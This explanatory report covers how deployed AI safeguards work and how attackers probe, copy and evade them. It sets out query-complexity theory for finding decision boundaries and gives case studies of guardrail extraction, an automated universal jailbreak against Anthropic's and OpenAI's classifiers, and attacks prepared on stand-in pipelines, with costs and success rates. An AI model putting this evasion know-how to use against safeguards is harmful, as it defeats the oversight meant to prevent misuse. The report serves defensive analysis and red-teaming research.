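# What attackers and defenders learn from AI safeguards in public use

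## What is a deployed safeguard, and what does it reveal?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large AI models over the internet, and some people could use these models to do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or designing viruses. A *safeguard* is any measure that stops or limits such misuse once a model is in public use. Safeguards include refusals that a developer trains into the model, monitoring of past conversations, account bans, and rules about who gets access. They also include *classifiers*, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that label a request or an answer as allowed or blocked.

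Anyone with an account can trigger these measures, by accident or on purpose. *Probing* means sending queries to a safeguard to learn how it decides. The prober normally has only *black-box access*, which means they can see inputs and outputs but not the code, the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the classifier's scores, which stay on the company's servers. The prober wants to find the *decision boundary*, the dividing line between inputs a classifier allows and inputs it blocks. Knowing that line well makes it easier to develop a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

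### One request, layer by layer

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a good example. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and is available only to vetted partners.

Suppose a programmer asks Fable 5 to look for security holes in a file of code. A classifier first checks everything the model is about to read, including files, search results and stored memory, so something the user never typed may cause a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns. If the classifier fires, a program that calls the model gets back an empty answer marked as a refusal. According to Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback*, the refusal usually comes with a sentence of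 explanation and the policy area, which can be hacking, biology, building rival AI models, copying out the model's reasoning, or a catch-all for other harms.

If the request passes the classifier, the model may still refuse because it was trained to. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) tell developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that both kinds of refusal carry the same label, and that they can recognise a classifier's block by the named policy area.

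A classifier also checks the answer while the model writes it. If it flags the answer, the text stops partway. The user then knows that the question was not blocked, that the model did not refuse, and roughly how far the answer had got before it became a problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built and tested such a system around an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. A first check that uses little compute screens all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate classifier. This second classifier judges the answer together with the question, because some answers look innocent on their own. If it finds no problem, the user gets an ordinary reply and cannot tell that the first check flagged the exchange.

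In Anthropic's chat apps, a blocked request usually goes to a weaker model, which is called *fallback*. Claude Opus 4.8 answers the hacking questions, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. The user sees a notice of the switch and the name of the model that answered. Developers have to turn fallback on themselves. They then get the answering model's name and the reason for the switch, but they wait longer for the first word because the wait includes the failed attempt.

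At launch, though, even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai. The programmer Simon Willison recorded that one safeguard, against requests for help with building frontier models, at first took effect without notice to the user, and that Anthropic made it visible in response to an outcry.

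Anyone can also learn from Anthropic's price list which classifiers the company trusts most. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, but only in the three areas where it measures few wrongly blocked requests: biology, frontier AI development and copying out the model's reasoning. At the launch price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a thousand blocked requests of 400 tokens cost $4 in total. That won't stop someone typing requests by hand, but the charges add up for a program that sends millions.

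The remaining layers have no effect that the user can see right away. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that operate across many requests. It can also act against the account, for example with a warning or a ban. A user who is banned days later has good evidence that someone noticed something, but learns little about where the boundary is, because the ban is not tied to any one of the hundreds of queries that came before it.

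The other observations help a prober find the boundary between allowed and blocked requests. In the simplest picture, a classifier gives each request $x$ a score $s(x)$, an estimate of how likely the request is to be harmful, and blocks it when $s(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold that the company picks. The decision boundary is the set of requests with $s(x) = \tau$. The prober sees neither $s$ nor $\tau$, but each reply shows which side of the boundary a request is on. If one of two nearly identical requests is blocked and the other is allowed, the boundary runs between them.

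A yes or no carries at most one bit of information. Fable 5's developer interface returns one of seven outcomes (allowed, five policy areas, and a refusal with no area given), so the outcome of each query carries at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits. The actual figure is much lower because most requests are allowed. The delay and the point at which an answer breaks off add a little more information.

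### The safety margin

A company can choose $\tau$ by first deciding how many unnecessary refusals it will accept. In their early tests, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Anthropic was willing to refuse far more harmless requests for Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that a request must "look very clearly safe" to get through. The *safety margin* is the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks as a precaution, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In the notation above, if the requests worth stopping are those that score at least $h$, the margin is the band $\tau \le s(x) < h$.

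The request from the programmer with the file of code falls in this band. Anthropic's published list sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Anthropic intends to allow benign work such as debugging, and to block both prohibited uses such as ransomware and "high-risk dual use" such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The remaining group, "low-risk dual use", lies between these and includes finding flaws that other available tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them. A programmer whose request is blocked therefore learns little about whether Anthropic objects to it.

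The margin limits what a jailbreak achieves. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only get requests in the margin through, from *narrow* harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and *universal* ones, which unlock a whole class of them. At the end of June, Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor, including the one that had led the US government to impose export controls on the model. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the reasoning is sound: a trick that slightly lowers a request's score will get harmless requests past the classifier long before it gets harmful ones through. The margin gives no protection against a trick that makes the classifier misread the request altogether.

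Safeguards also block some harmless requests, which are called *false positives*. At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of traffic. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is only an upper limit, a session contains many exchanges, and the earlier classifiers covered fewer topics. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic was therefore willing to let Fable 5 answer most of the biology questions it had been turning away. The retraining also moved the boundary between allowed and blocked requests, so anything a prober had learned about it in June was partly out of date.

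False-positive figures may not include every harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, describes a wider safety margin and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It defines a false positive as a use "the classifier is not intended to block", so a harmless request that the margin catches on purpose may not count, though the effect on the user is the same.

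### Three kinds of leak

A refusal can give away where the boundary lies, which layer acted, and something about the material that the user submitted.

Attackers can learn a safeguard's boundary faster when it gives a reason for refusing. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that pays a user's rent. The landlord sends notice of a rent increase, and an attacker inserts a new bank account into the notice. The safeguard blocks the payment. If it reports only that the request can't go through, the agent gives up and the legitimate increase goes unpaid. If it names the rule that the payment broke, the agent knows what to fix, but the attacker also learns what to fake to get past the safeguard.

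In these tests, a safeguard's explanations helped attackers, but training the messages against an attacker removed almost all of that advantage. The attacker could read every public message but none of the safeguard's private reasoning. Attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time against a silent safeguard and 39.3% when its explanations followed hand-written rules. Messages trained against such an attacker brought the rate back down to 31.1%, and the agent completed 9.8 percentage points more of its honest tasks while under attack.

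Which layer acted matters to an attacker because a trick that fools a classifier may do nothing to the model's own training, and vice versa. Fable 5's interface largely shows which layer acted. Many other products return the same bland apology in either case, but an attacker may still be able to tell the layers apart. Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*, distinguished a filter's block from the model's own refusal with an average F1 score of 98% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number). They had black-box access and no prior knowledge of the systems they tested. They used only 40 prompts per system, across 162 configurations, according to a summary also titled *Behind the Refusal* (2026) from Mindgard, the security company involved in the research. The researchers assembled those configurations themselves from nine filters and three models, so the result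 may not carry over in full to live products.

Evaluators can also credit a refusal to the wrong layer. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) counted how many of the refusals that an evaluation would credit to a filter actually came from it. In one test, where the filter read the attacks exactly as the attacker had sent them, the filter produced 28 refusals (45%) and the model behind it produced the other 34. Under other assumptions about what the filter reads, its share ranged from 0% to 99%.

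CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests that when a model's safeguards block work on submitted code, the block can hint at a flaw in the code. CrowdStrike sells security products, and there is little independent support for this idea. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, quotes refusals that name the exact type of weakness the requested code would contain, in one case by its number in a public catalogue of software flaws. But those requests had asked for the weakness, so the refusals gave the requester no new information.

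A block without an explanation is evidence of flawed code only to the extent that the classifier stops flawed code more often than sound code. A wide safety margin brings those two rates closer together. Anthropic says the classifier it added to Fable 5 at the end of June flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and a block from a classifier like that is weak evidence that the code is flawed.

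### Who does the probing

Most people who trigger a safeguard aren't looking for anything forbidden. A casual user whose question is blocked tries two or three other wordings and then gives up. On the server, these attempts look just like the first minute of a serious attack. Anthropic even advises users that editing the earlier message before retrying often helps.

Hobbyists work in the evenings, with little money, because they enjoy the puzzle. The time needed by *red teams* (people who attack a system in the interest of its owner or the public) gives some idea of how far hobbyists can get. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, red-teamers took an average of 27 hours, by their own count, to find each universal jailbreak in an older classifier system. An improved version yielded only one, after 100 hours. At about two hours an evening, 27 hours takes two weeks and 100 hours takes nearly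 two months, by which time most hobbyists will have given up.

Criminals will spend money on accounts and automation only as long as they expect to earn it back. If a weaker model without such safeguards will do the job, they have no reason to bother with the safeguarded one.

States can pay specialists to work on a single safeguard for months without needing to make a profit. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and it expects sophisticated users to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Such an attacker may send only a few queries, all of them plausible.

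Rival developers mostly want ordinary answers in enormous numbers, rather than forbidden ones, to train a competing model on, a practice known as *distillation*. Anthropic reports that it has found large-scale attempts to do this. A developer collecting millions of answers can easily tolerate losing one query in ten, so a safeguard that judges each request separately does little to hinder the project unless it blocks nearly all of them.

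## How much can be learned from yes-or-no answers?

Learning theorists study a general version of the prober's problem. A learner tries to work out a hidden rule that sorts inputs into two classes by submitting inputs and seeing which class each one falls into. Theorists call each submission a *membership query* and measure a rule's difficulty by the number of queries the learner needs.

### A single hidden threshold

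Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the rule blocks every input at or above a threshold $\tau$. The learner submits 0.5. If the rule blocks it, $\tau$ is at most 0.5, and if not, $\tau$ is higher. Either answer rules out half of the interval, and the learner next submits the midpoint of the remaining half. After $n$ queries the remaining interval has width $2^{-n}$, so 20 queries locate the threshold to about one part in a million, and 30 queries to about one part in a billion.

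Narrowing a gap of width $G$ to $\eta$ takes $\lceil \log_2 (G/\eta) \rceil$ queries, and no method does better in the worst case. For example, nineteen yes-or-no answers can form only $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ different patterns, too few to tell a million positions apart.

The learner is this fast because it can choose its inputs. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) compares it with a learner that sees only randomly drawn examples. The second learner needs on the order of $1/\eta$ examples, or a million when the first needs 20. Nearly all the random examples are wasted because they fall where the learner already knows the answer.

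This search needs few queries because of two conditions that don't hold for text. The inputs lie on a line, so there is always a midpoint to try, and the two answers are equally likely at each step.

### Rules with many features

A spam filter checks thousands of features of a message, such as which words it contains. The simplest kind of filter is a *linear classifier*, which gives each feature $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ and blocks the message when $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n > T$ for some threshold $T$. The boundary between blocked and allowed messages is then flat, which means it is a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three.

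Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many queries a spammer needs to get past such a rule. Their spammer has an ideal message $x^a$ that the filter blocks, and also knows some other message that it allows. Changing the ideal message has a cost, since an advertisement sells less without the product's name. Lowd and Meek write the cost as

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|,$$

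where $a_i$ says how much the spammer minds changing feature $i$. The goal is an allowed message whose cost is as low as possible, or nearly so.

For features that vary continuously, they proved that the spammer can get within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the lowest cost, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. The number of queries needed is *polynomial* in the number of features and in the length of the numbers that describe the rule and the starting messages. This means it grows like a fixed power, such as the square, instead of multiplying with every feature added. The proof relies on the boundary being flat. A feature's weight is the same everywhere, so the spammer can measure it once, and the lowest-cost way across the boundary is to change the single feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

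Features that are either present or absent, like words, are harder. Even deciding whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always works. If all changes count equally, the spammer can still use polynomially many queries to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning the full rule.

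Lowd and Meek also ran the search against two spam filters they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer needed a median of 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other when choosing from a list of 23,000 words. The medians fell to between 9,000 and 25,000 with lists of 1,000 words. More than half of the resulting messages needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum possible, and none needed more than 50% extra. These figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a single word that changed the verdict, which made up 16% of runs for the first filter and 28% for the second. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expected that someone who knew the domain could succeed with far fewer queries.

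*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result from flat boundaries to curved ones, provided that either the blocked region or the allowed region is convex. A region is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. Let $D$ be the number of features, and $L$ the number of halving steps the search would take along a single line. If the blocked region is convex, the attacker needs on the order of $L + \sqrt{L}\,D$ queries. If the allowed region is convex, the number grows roughly like $D^5$.

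Suppose there are 100 features, and an attacker who initially knows the lowest cost only to within a factor of 1,000 wants to get within 1% of it. Then $L$ is 10. If the blocked region is convex, Nelson and colleagues proved that the attacker needs at most 1,810 queries, and that no method can guarantee success with fewer than 100. If the allowed region is convex, $D^5$ is ten billion, and a polynomial bound that large wouldn't be much use to a spammer.

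The number of queries also depends on how the attacker measures changes. The figures above are for an attacker who adds up the changes to each feature, as in Lowd and Meek's formula. If the attacker instead wants to keep the straight-line distance small, and the blocked region is convex, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. For 100 features, even getting within 50% of the shortest distance can take more than three trillion queries.

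### Copying the rule, or getting past it once

So far the attacker has wanted *evasion*, which means getting one input past the filter. In *extraction*, which is more ambitious, the attacker builds a copy of the filter's rule from its observed answers. The attacker can then test inputs on this copy, called a *surrogate*, without sending anything more to the real filter.

Extraction usually takes more queries than evasion because the copy has to agree with the original almost everywhere. Even a linear rule with $d$ features takes on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits to describe with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025, *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*). Each answer gives at most one bit, so with 100 features and an error of one in a million, any method needs roughly 2,000 queries. The gap is much wider for convex regions in general, where extraction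 can take exponentially many queries, while evasion takes polynomially many if changes to the input are measured feature by feature and added up.

After any number of queries, many different rules still fit all the answers so far. Someone copying the rule has to keep querying until the remaining possible rules agree on nearly every input. But someone evading it can stop after finding one input that is good enough under every remaining rule, even if those rules disagree about everything else.

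Evasion isn't always easy, though. Lowd and Meek give the example of a rule that blocks everything except two inputs. The attacker knows one of these and wants to find the other. Each failed query rules out only one candidate, so with 100 yes-or-no features the attacker has to guess among about $10^{30}$ possibilities. Proofs that evasion takes few queries depend on the boundary between blocked and allowed inputs having a regular shape.

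Attackers can also extract a copy of a model as a first step towards evading the original, and the copy doesn't have to be very good. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes work by Papernot and others on copies of neural networks that agreed with the original only about 80% of the time. Inputs designed to fool the copy still fooled the original with high probability.

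### What a score adds to a label

Tramèr and colleagues mainly studied online prediction services, many of which returned a confidence score with each label. They found that extracting a model took far fewer queries with these scores than with labels alone.

Logistic regression, a common type of model, computes a probability $\sigma(w \cdot x + \beta)$ for an input $x$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, $w$ is the list of $d$ weights and $\beta$ is a constant. Anyone who sees the probability can undo $\sigma$, which leaves a linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns. So $d+1$ suitable queries recover the whole model, just as two points determine a straight line. In the researchers' tests, this took 41 queries on average. Copying the model about as well from yes-or-no labels alone took about 2,050 queries, or 50 times as many, although another method reached 99% agreement with the original in 827.

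The advantage also held for small neural networks. With scores, an average of 5,410 queries gave copies that were more than 99.9% accurate. With labels alone, 108,200 queries gave copies that agreed with the original on 98% to 99% of inputs, depending on how the researchers chose the test inputs.

For models with several classes, rounding the scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did much better than an attack that used only labels. A score between 0 and 1 has 101 possible values when rounded to two decimal places, so it can carry up to 6.7 bits of information.

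Withholding scores therefore makes sense for a defender whose users don't need them. But it only multiplies the attacker's costs, which were already tiny for a linear model. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction at the time, so 2,050 queries cost about 20 cents.

### Why filters for language are harder to search

There are about $10^{200}$ ways to fill 50 places with words from a vocabulary of 10,000. That number alone wouldn't protect a filter. If all those messages lay in order along a line with a single threshold, 665 queries would find it. But messages can't be searched this way, because nobody can write the message exactly halfway between an innocent request and a forbidden one, and changing one word may reverse the meaning or destroy it.

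Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is far from practice. They let the attacker submit any list of feature values. A real attacker may not know what the features are, may get unreliable answers, and can submit only real objects such as emails. Even after working out which feature values would get through, a real attacker still has to write a message that has them.

Finding a filter's boundary is also different from finding a mistake in it. If someone edits a forbidden request step by step until it becomes innocent, the filter's verdict must change somewhere along the way. With a good filter, it changes about where the request stops being useful to that person. They have then found a point on the boundary but gained nothing, because they need a request that the filter wrongly allows.

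Such places are rare in a good filter, so most attempts are blocked, and the attacker learns almost nothing from each block. In the threshold search, each answer gave a full bit because the learner could not predict it. If only one attempt in 10,000 gets through, the attacker already expects a block, so seeing one provides only about 0.00014 bits. Averaged over blocks and successes, a query provides about 0.0015 bits.

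Diakonikolas and colleagues worked out how many queries it takes to learn a linear rule when one answer is rarer than the other. If the rarer answer comes up with probability $p$, the learner needs about $1/p$ queries to see it once. After that, a learner who can compose any input needs a number of further queries that grows in proportion to the number of features, $d$, and only slowly with the accuracy wanted. A learner who must pick from a pool of existing examples needs roughly $d/p$ queries in total, unless the pool is astronomically large, because finding the first rare example gives little help in finding the second. With 100 features and $p = 1/10{,}000$, that is about a million queries. A person who writes messages is somewhere between these two learners, because they can compose new text but can't hit a chosen point in the filter's feature space.

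The proof covers linear rules and inputs that follow a bell curve, so the numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts for text. The $1/p$ term comes entirely from the search for the first rare examples, and a learner who gets a few of them from somewhere else can skip that search. This probably holds for text too, so an attacker who shares one success could save the others thousands of failed attempts.

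### Answering at random

A defender could try to spoil the search by making some answers random. Suppose a filter blocks one wording 50% of the time and another 60% of the time, and an attacker wants to know which does better. The attacker submits each wording $n$ times and compares the fractions blocked. By chance, each fraction differs from the true rate by about $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. To detect a difference of size $d$, the attacker has to bring this error below $d$, which takes on the order of $1/d^2$ queries. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) treats this as a well-known fact about telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 queries, and a difference of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000.

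The price is much lower when one of the rates is exactly zero. If one wording never gets through and the other gets through 1% of the time, a single success settles the matter, and about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing one. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) gives the general result, which is on the order of $1/d$ queries instead of $1/d^2$. A formula that covers both cases appears in an unlikely place, a quantum physics paper called *Optimal testing of fermionic and bosonic Gaussian states* (2026). To tell rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, it is enough to take on the order of

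$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(\sqrt{p_2}-\sqrt{p_1})^2}$$

samples.

Noise has a similar effect on the search for a threshold. If the rule gives the wrong answer with probability $q$, each answer carries only $1 - H(q)$ bits, where $H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) shows that the number of queries needed is about the noiseless number divided by this quantity. The 20 queries of the first example become about 38 with 10% wrong answers and about 690 with 40%. The information disappears only at 50%, when the filter answers everyone at random. Below that, the expected error still shrinks exponentially with the number of queries, according to a result cited in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015).

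Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that copying most linear rules from labels alone cost $0.09 in queries at Amazon's rates, and $3.65 if the service flipped some of its answers at random as a defence. They concluded that flipping answers with a small, constant probability is "not effective". Making the noise depend on the input worked better against attackers who chose their queries, but failed against ordinary learning from random examples. They suspect that a defender can't prevent copying without giving up some accuracy.

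A safeguard can tolerate less random error in its answers than a prediction service can. If it lets through one harmful request in ten at random, a persistent user can succeed in about ten attempts without learning how the safeguard works. If it instead blocks only harmless requests at random, it hinders the attacker at the expense of ordinary users. Random errors do make an attacker send more queries, which gives anyone watching the traffic more chances to notice the repetition.

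### Is there always a gap to find?

With enough queries, black-box access to a classifier becomes as good as having its code. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) compares the two by how many queries the attacker may send, and an attacker with an unlimited number knows the classifier's rule exactly. The paper also proves that a reliable attack needs a minimum number of queries, which depends on how varied the classifier's possible boundaries are. A defender may therefore be able to force attackers to send more queries by choosing a training method whose boundaries are hard to guess in advance.

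Making attackers search longer would be a complete defence only if there were no gaps to find. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that some language models will always have gaps in their protection if the filter guarding them uses much less computation than the model. For a filter in public use, the practical question is therefore how hard it is to find a gap.

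## What has probing achieved against deployed safeguards?

No one has proved how hard it is to find a gap in a filter for language, so the evidence has to come from people who have tried. They have copied some safeguards, bypassed others, and recently failed against a few. Most of the headline numbers are hard to compare because these people worked under very different conditions.

### Copying a safeguard

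In 2019, researchers at the firm Silent Break Security copied part of Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter that organisations use to screen incoming mail, according to PromptRiskDB's case record *ProofPoint Evasion*. The filter gave each message spam scores and wrote them into the email's header, a block of technical information that mail programs normally hide. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the official US record of the flaw, notes that anyone who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of the model behind them.

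The scores leaked through bounced emails. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that if someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the customer's own mail server might return the message with the score still in its header. An outsider could therefore get a score for each message. Tramèr and colleagues found that copying a model takes far fewer queries with numerical scores than with yes-or-no answers.

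It is less clear how much the copy achieved. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the researchers used the copy to write malicious emails that the live system scored well and did not detect. Proofpoint replied that the copied score was an intermediate value, which the product didn't use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind it played no part in detecting viruses. Most customers also ran a second engine, whose scoring changed in real time and differed for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10 and had an obvious interest in a low rating, but the two accounts are compatible. The emails got past one component, but others that the customer had switched on could still have kept them out of the inbox.

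Customers could close the leak by no longer adding the header. Proofpoint told them this would not make the product less effective, since the header's main use was to let them see how the filter had scored their mail.

Chatbot companies keep their classifiers' scores private, so anyone copying a chatbot's safeguards has to learn from its replies. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) used replies from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 to train a small open model to imitate each chatbot's safeguards. They reported a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in fees.

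The 92% agreement between the small model and ChatGPT comes from a multiple-choice questionnaire about values, covering nine ethical and philosophical dimensions. It doesn't measure how often the small model matches ChatGPT's safeguards when responding to requests. Chatbots trained on much the same text probably give similar answers to such a questionnaire even if neither has been trained to copy the other. Interpreting the 92% would require knowing how the small model scored before its training.

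Other measurements in the same study compare behaviour more directly, and on these the copies seem to match the originals less closely. On a set of jailbreak prompts, an automatic rater gave ChatGPT a toxicity score of 0.025 and its copy 0.201, eight times as high. The scores were 0.114 and 0.277 for DeepSeek, and 0.054 and 0.294 for Qwen3. On a second set of prompts the gaps were smaller, and one of the raters, GPT-4o, scored the copies as slightly less toxic than the originals. This is still a mismatch, because an attacker wants a copy that shows where the original's boundary is, and a copy that is too strict also misplaces it.

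The copies also distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with 84% to 90% accuracy. But a good classifier trained without any contact with ChatGPT could match that, so the figure doesn't show whether a copy makes the same mistakes as the original, and an attacker is looking for those mistakes.

It's also uncertain what Yao and colleagues copied. They treated each chatbot and its safeguards as one system, so a refusal could have come from a filter or from the model's own training. They showed that a rough imitation of a chatbot's refusals takes few resources to make, but they didn't test whether an attacker could use one to prepare an attack on the original. An imperfect copy might still be enough for that, as the earlier work on neural networks showed.

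### Getting past one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched directly for ways past deployed classifiers, without first building a copy of them. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports automated attacks on two of the strongest classifier systems then in use: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The only feedback the attacking program received was whether each request was blocked.

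Each attack produced a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on biological misuse questions that weren't used to develop it. The attack on Anthropic's system took about 660,000 queries and cost $330. The attack on OpenAI's took about 800,000 and cost $210. In 2005, Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed a median of 261,000 queries against the harder of two spam filters, so the newer classifiers raised the count less than one might have hoped.

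The institute graded the answers by checking them for specific technical details. Against Anthropic's system, the average score rose from zero to 25.5%, and then to 68% once the researchers added basic prompting. Against OpenAI's system, it reached 75.6%. If the attacker could ask each question 50 times and keep the best answer, the average rose from 68% to 80.4% for Anthropic's system and from 75.6% to 94.3% for OpenAI's.

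This is stronger evidence than most claims of a jailbreak, because the owners of both systems confirmed it. Anthropic verified that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. People had already spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's system by hand, with only one full success.

The $330 price understates the effort, though, because it covers only the final run, which followed months of research and development. When a researcher at a leading AI company tried to reproduce the attack, it took several weeks, even with the institute's help. The attack also dealt only with the classifiers. To stop the model itself from refusing, the team added a simpler jailbreak that a person had found, a kind it considers much easier to develop.

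The institute also worked on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban, and this probably matters more than the money. If a company closed any account after 100 blocked requests, and half of an attacker's queries were blocked, the attacker would use up 3,300 accounts over 660,000 queries. The institute expects that repeated flags on standard accounts would lead to bans, and it advises companies to watch for patterns across many queries. Charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic does for some topics, would be less of an obstacle. At $8 per million input tokens, the price in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), 660,000 requests of 400 tokens would cost about $2,100.

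The yes-or-no answers contained enough information to break both classifiers, but nobody has shown that an outsider with ordinary accounts could have collected it.

Both companies have since added defences against this attack. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, had spent about five days trying the institute's technique on safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The firm obtained some single answers and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. This is only weak evidence that the newer safeguards are better, since five days was a short trial if an expert with the inventors' help needed several weeks to get the technique working.

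An attacker can avoid bans and charges by preparing the attack on another system. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *STACK* on a pipeline they built from open models, with one classifier checking requests and another checking answers. They used plainly harmful requests and counted only maximally harmful answers as successes. Attackers who could query the pipeline and see which layer had blocked them succeeded on 71% of the requests. Attackers who prepared entirely on a stand-in, without querying the target before the attack, succeeded on 33%.

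Neither figure applies directly to a commercial product. The pipeline protected a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, and its classifiers were smaller still. But the researchers made the classifiers strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most products could tolerate. The 33% also depends on the choice of stand-in. The researchers could see inside theirs and had also designed the target. Someone attacking Fable 5 would have to guess which stand-in resembles Anthropic's classifiers, so I'd expect a lower success rate.

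Even a much lower rate would matter, because this attack leaves almost nothing to detect beforehand. A company that watches for hundreds of thousands of suspicious queries would see no sign of it until someone asked the first harmful question they actually wanted answered.

In the same experiment, McKenzie and colleagues first ran three existing attacks against the pipeline, and all three failed on every plainly harmful request. Their own attack then succeeded on 71% of those requests, although the defence had not changed. A safeguard that stops every known jailbreak may only have been tested against attacks that its designers or testers already had in mind.

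### How long recent models hold out

Tests by people look much better for the defenders. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a policy paper from a Washington think tank, cites a result Anthropic published in January 2026. In more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, testers found no universal jailbreak, although they did find narrower ones.

That comes to about two attempts a minute, and the total is less than a third of the queries in the institute's automated run against Anthropic's classifiers. January's failure and February's success therefore don't contradict each other. They may not concern the same system either, since the institute identifies its target by the 3,700 hours of earlier attacks, which were a different test from January's. Automated attacks with unlimited queries may find weaknesses that manual attacks miss. The evidence fits that explanation as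 well as it fits CNAS's, in which defenders were ahead in January and attackers from February.

Later hacking tests cover newer models. The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and the others come from the reports Anthropic published with its models.

| Safeguards tested (2026) | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | UK AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
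| Fable 5, June | UK AISI | A few hours | Answers to single harmful questions |
| Fable 5, June | UK AISI | About two more days | Some steps of longer attacks, not reliably whole ones |
| Close copy of Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8, June | Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Fable 5, June | Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Fable 5.1, September | Trajectory Labs | 74 hours, 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak |
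| Fable 5.1, September | 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable in an attack |

The institute warned against treating the hours in the first three rows as a measure of how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models. It had little time with Fable 5 and had to adapt its methods to long tasks in which the model acts on its own. Its results were also interim, and testing was still going on when the model came out.

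The GPT-5.5 jailbreak that took six hours worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and the final ones may be stronger.

The bounty drew a hundred thousand attempts, but its rules kept out the most dangerous kind of attacker. Participants couldn't connect their own programs to the model, which ruled out heavy automation, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists both restrictions as reasons for caution. The results are good evidence of what patient hobbyists can do, but weak evidence of what a team that can automate could do.

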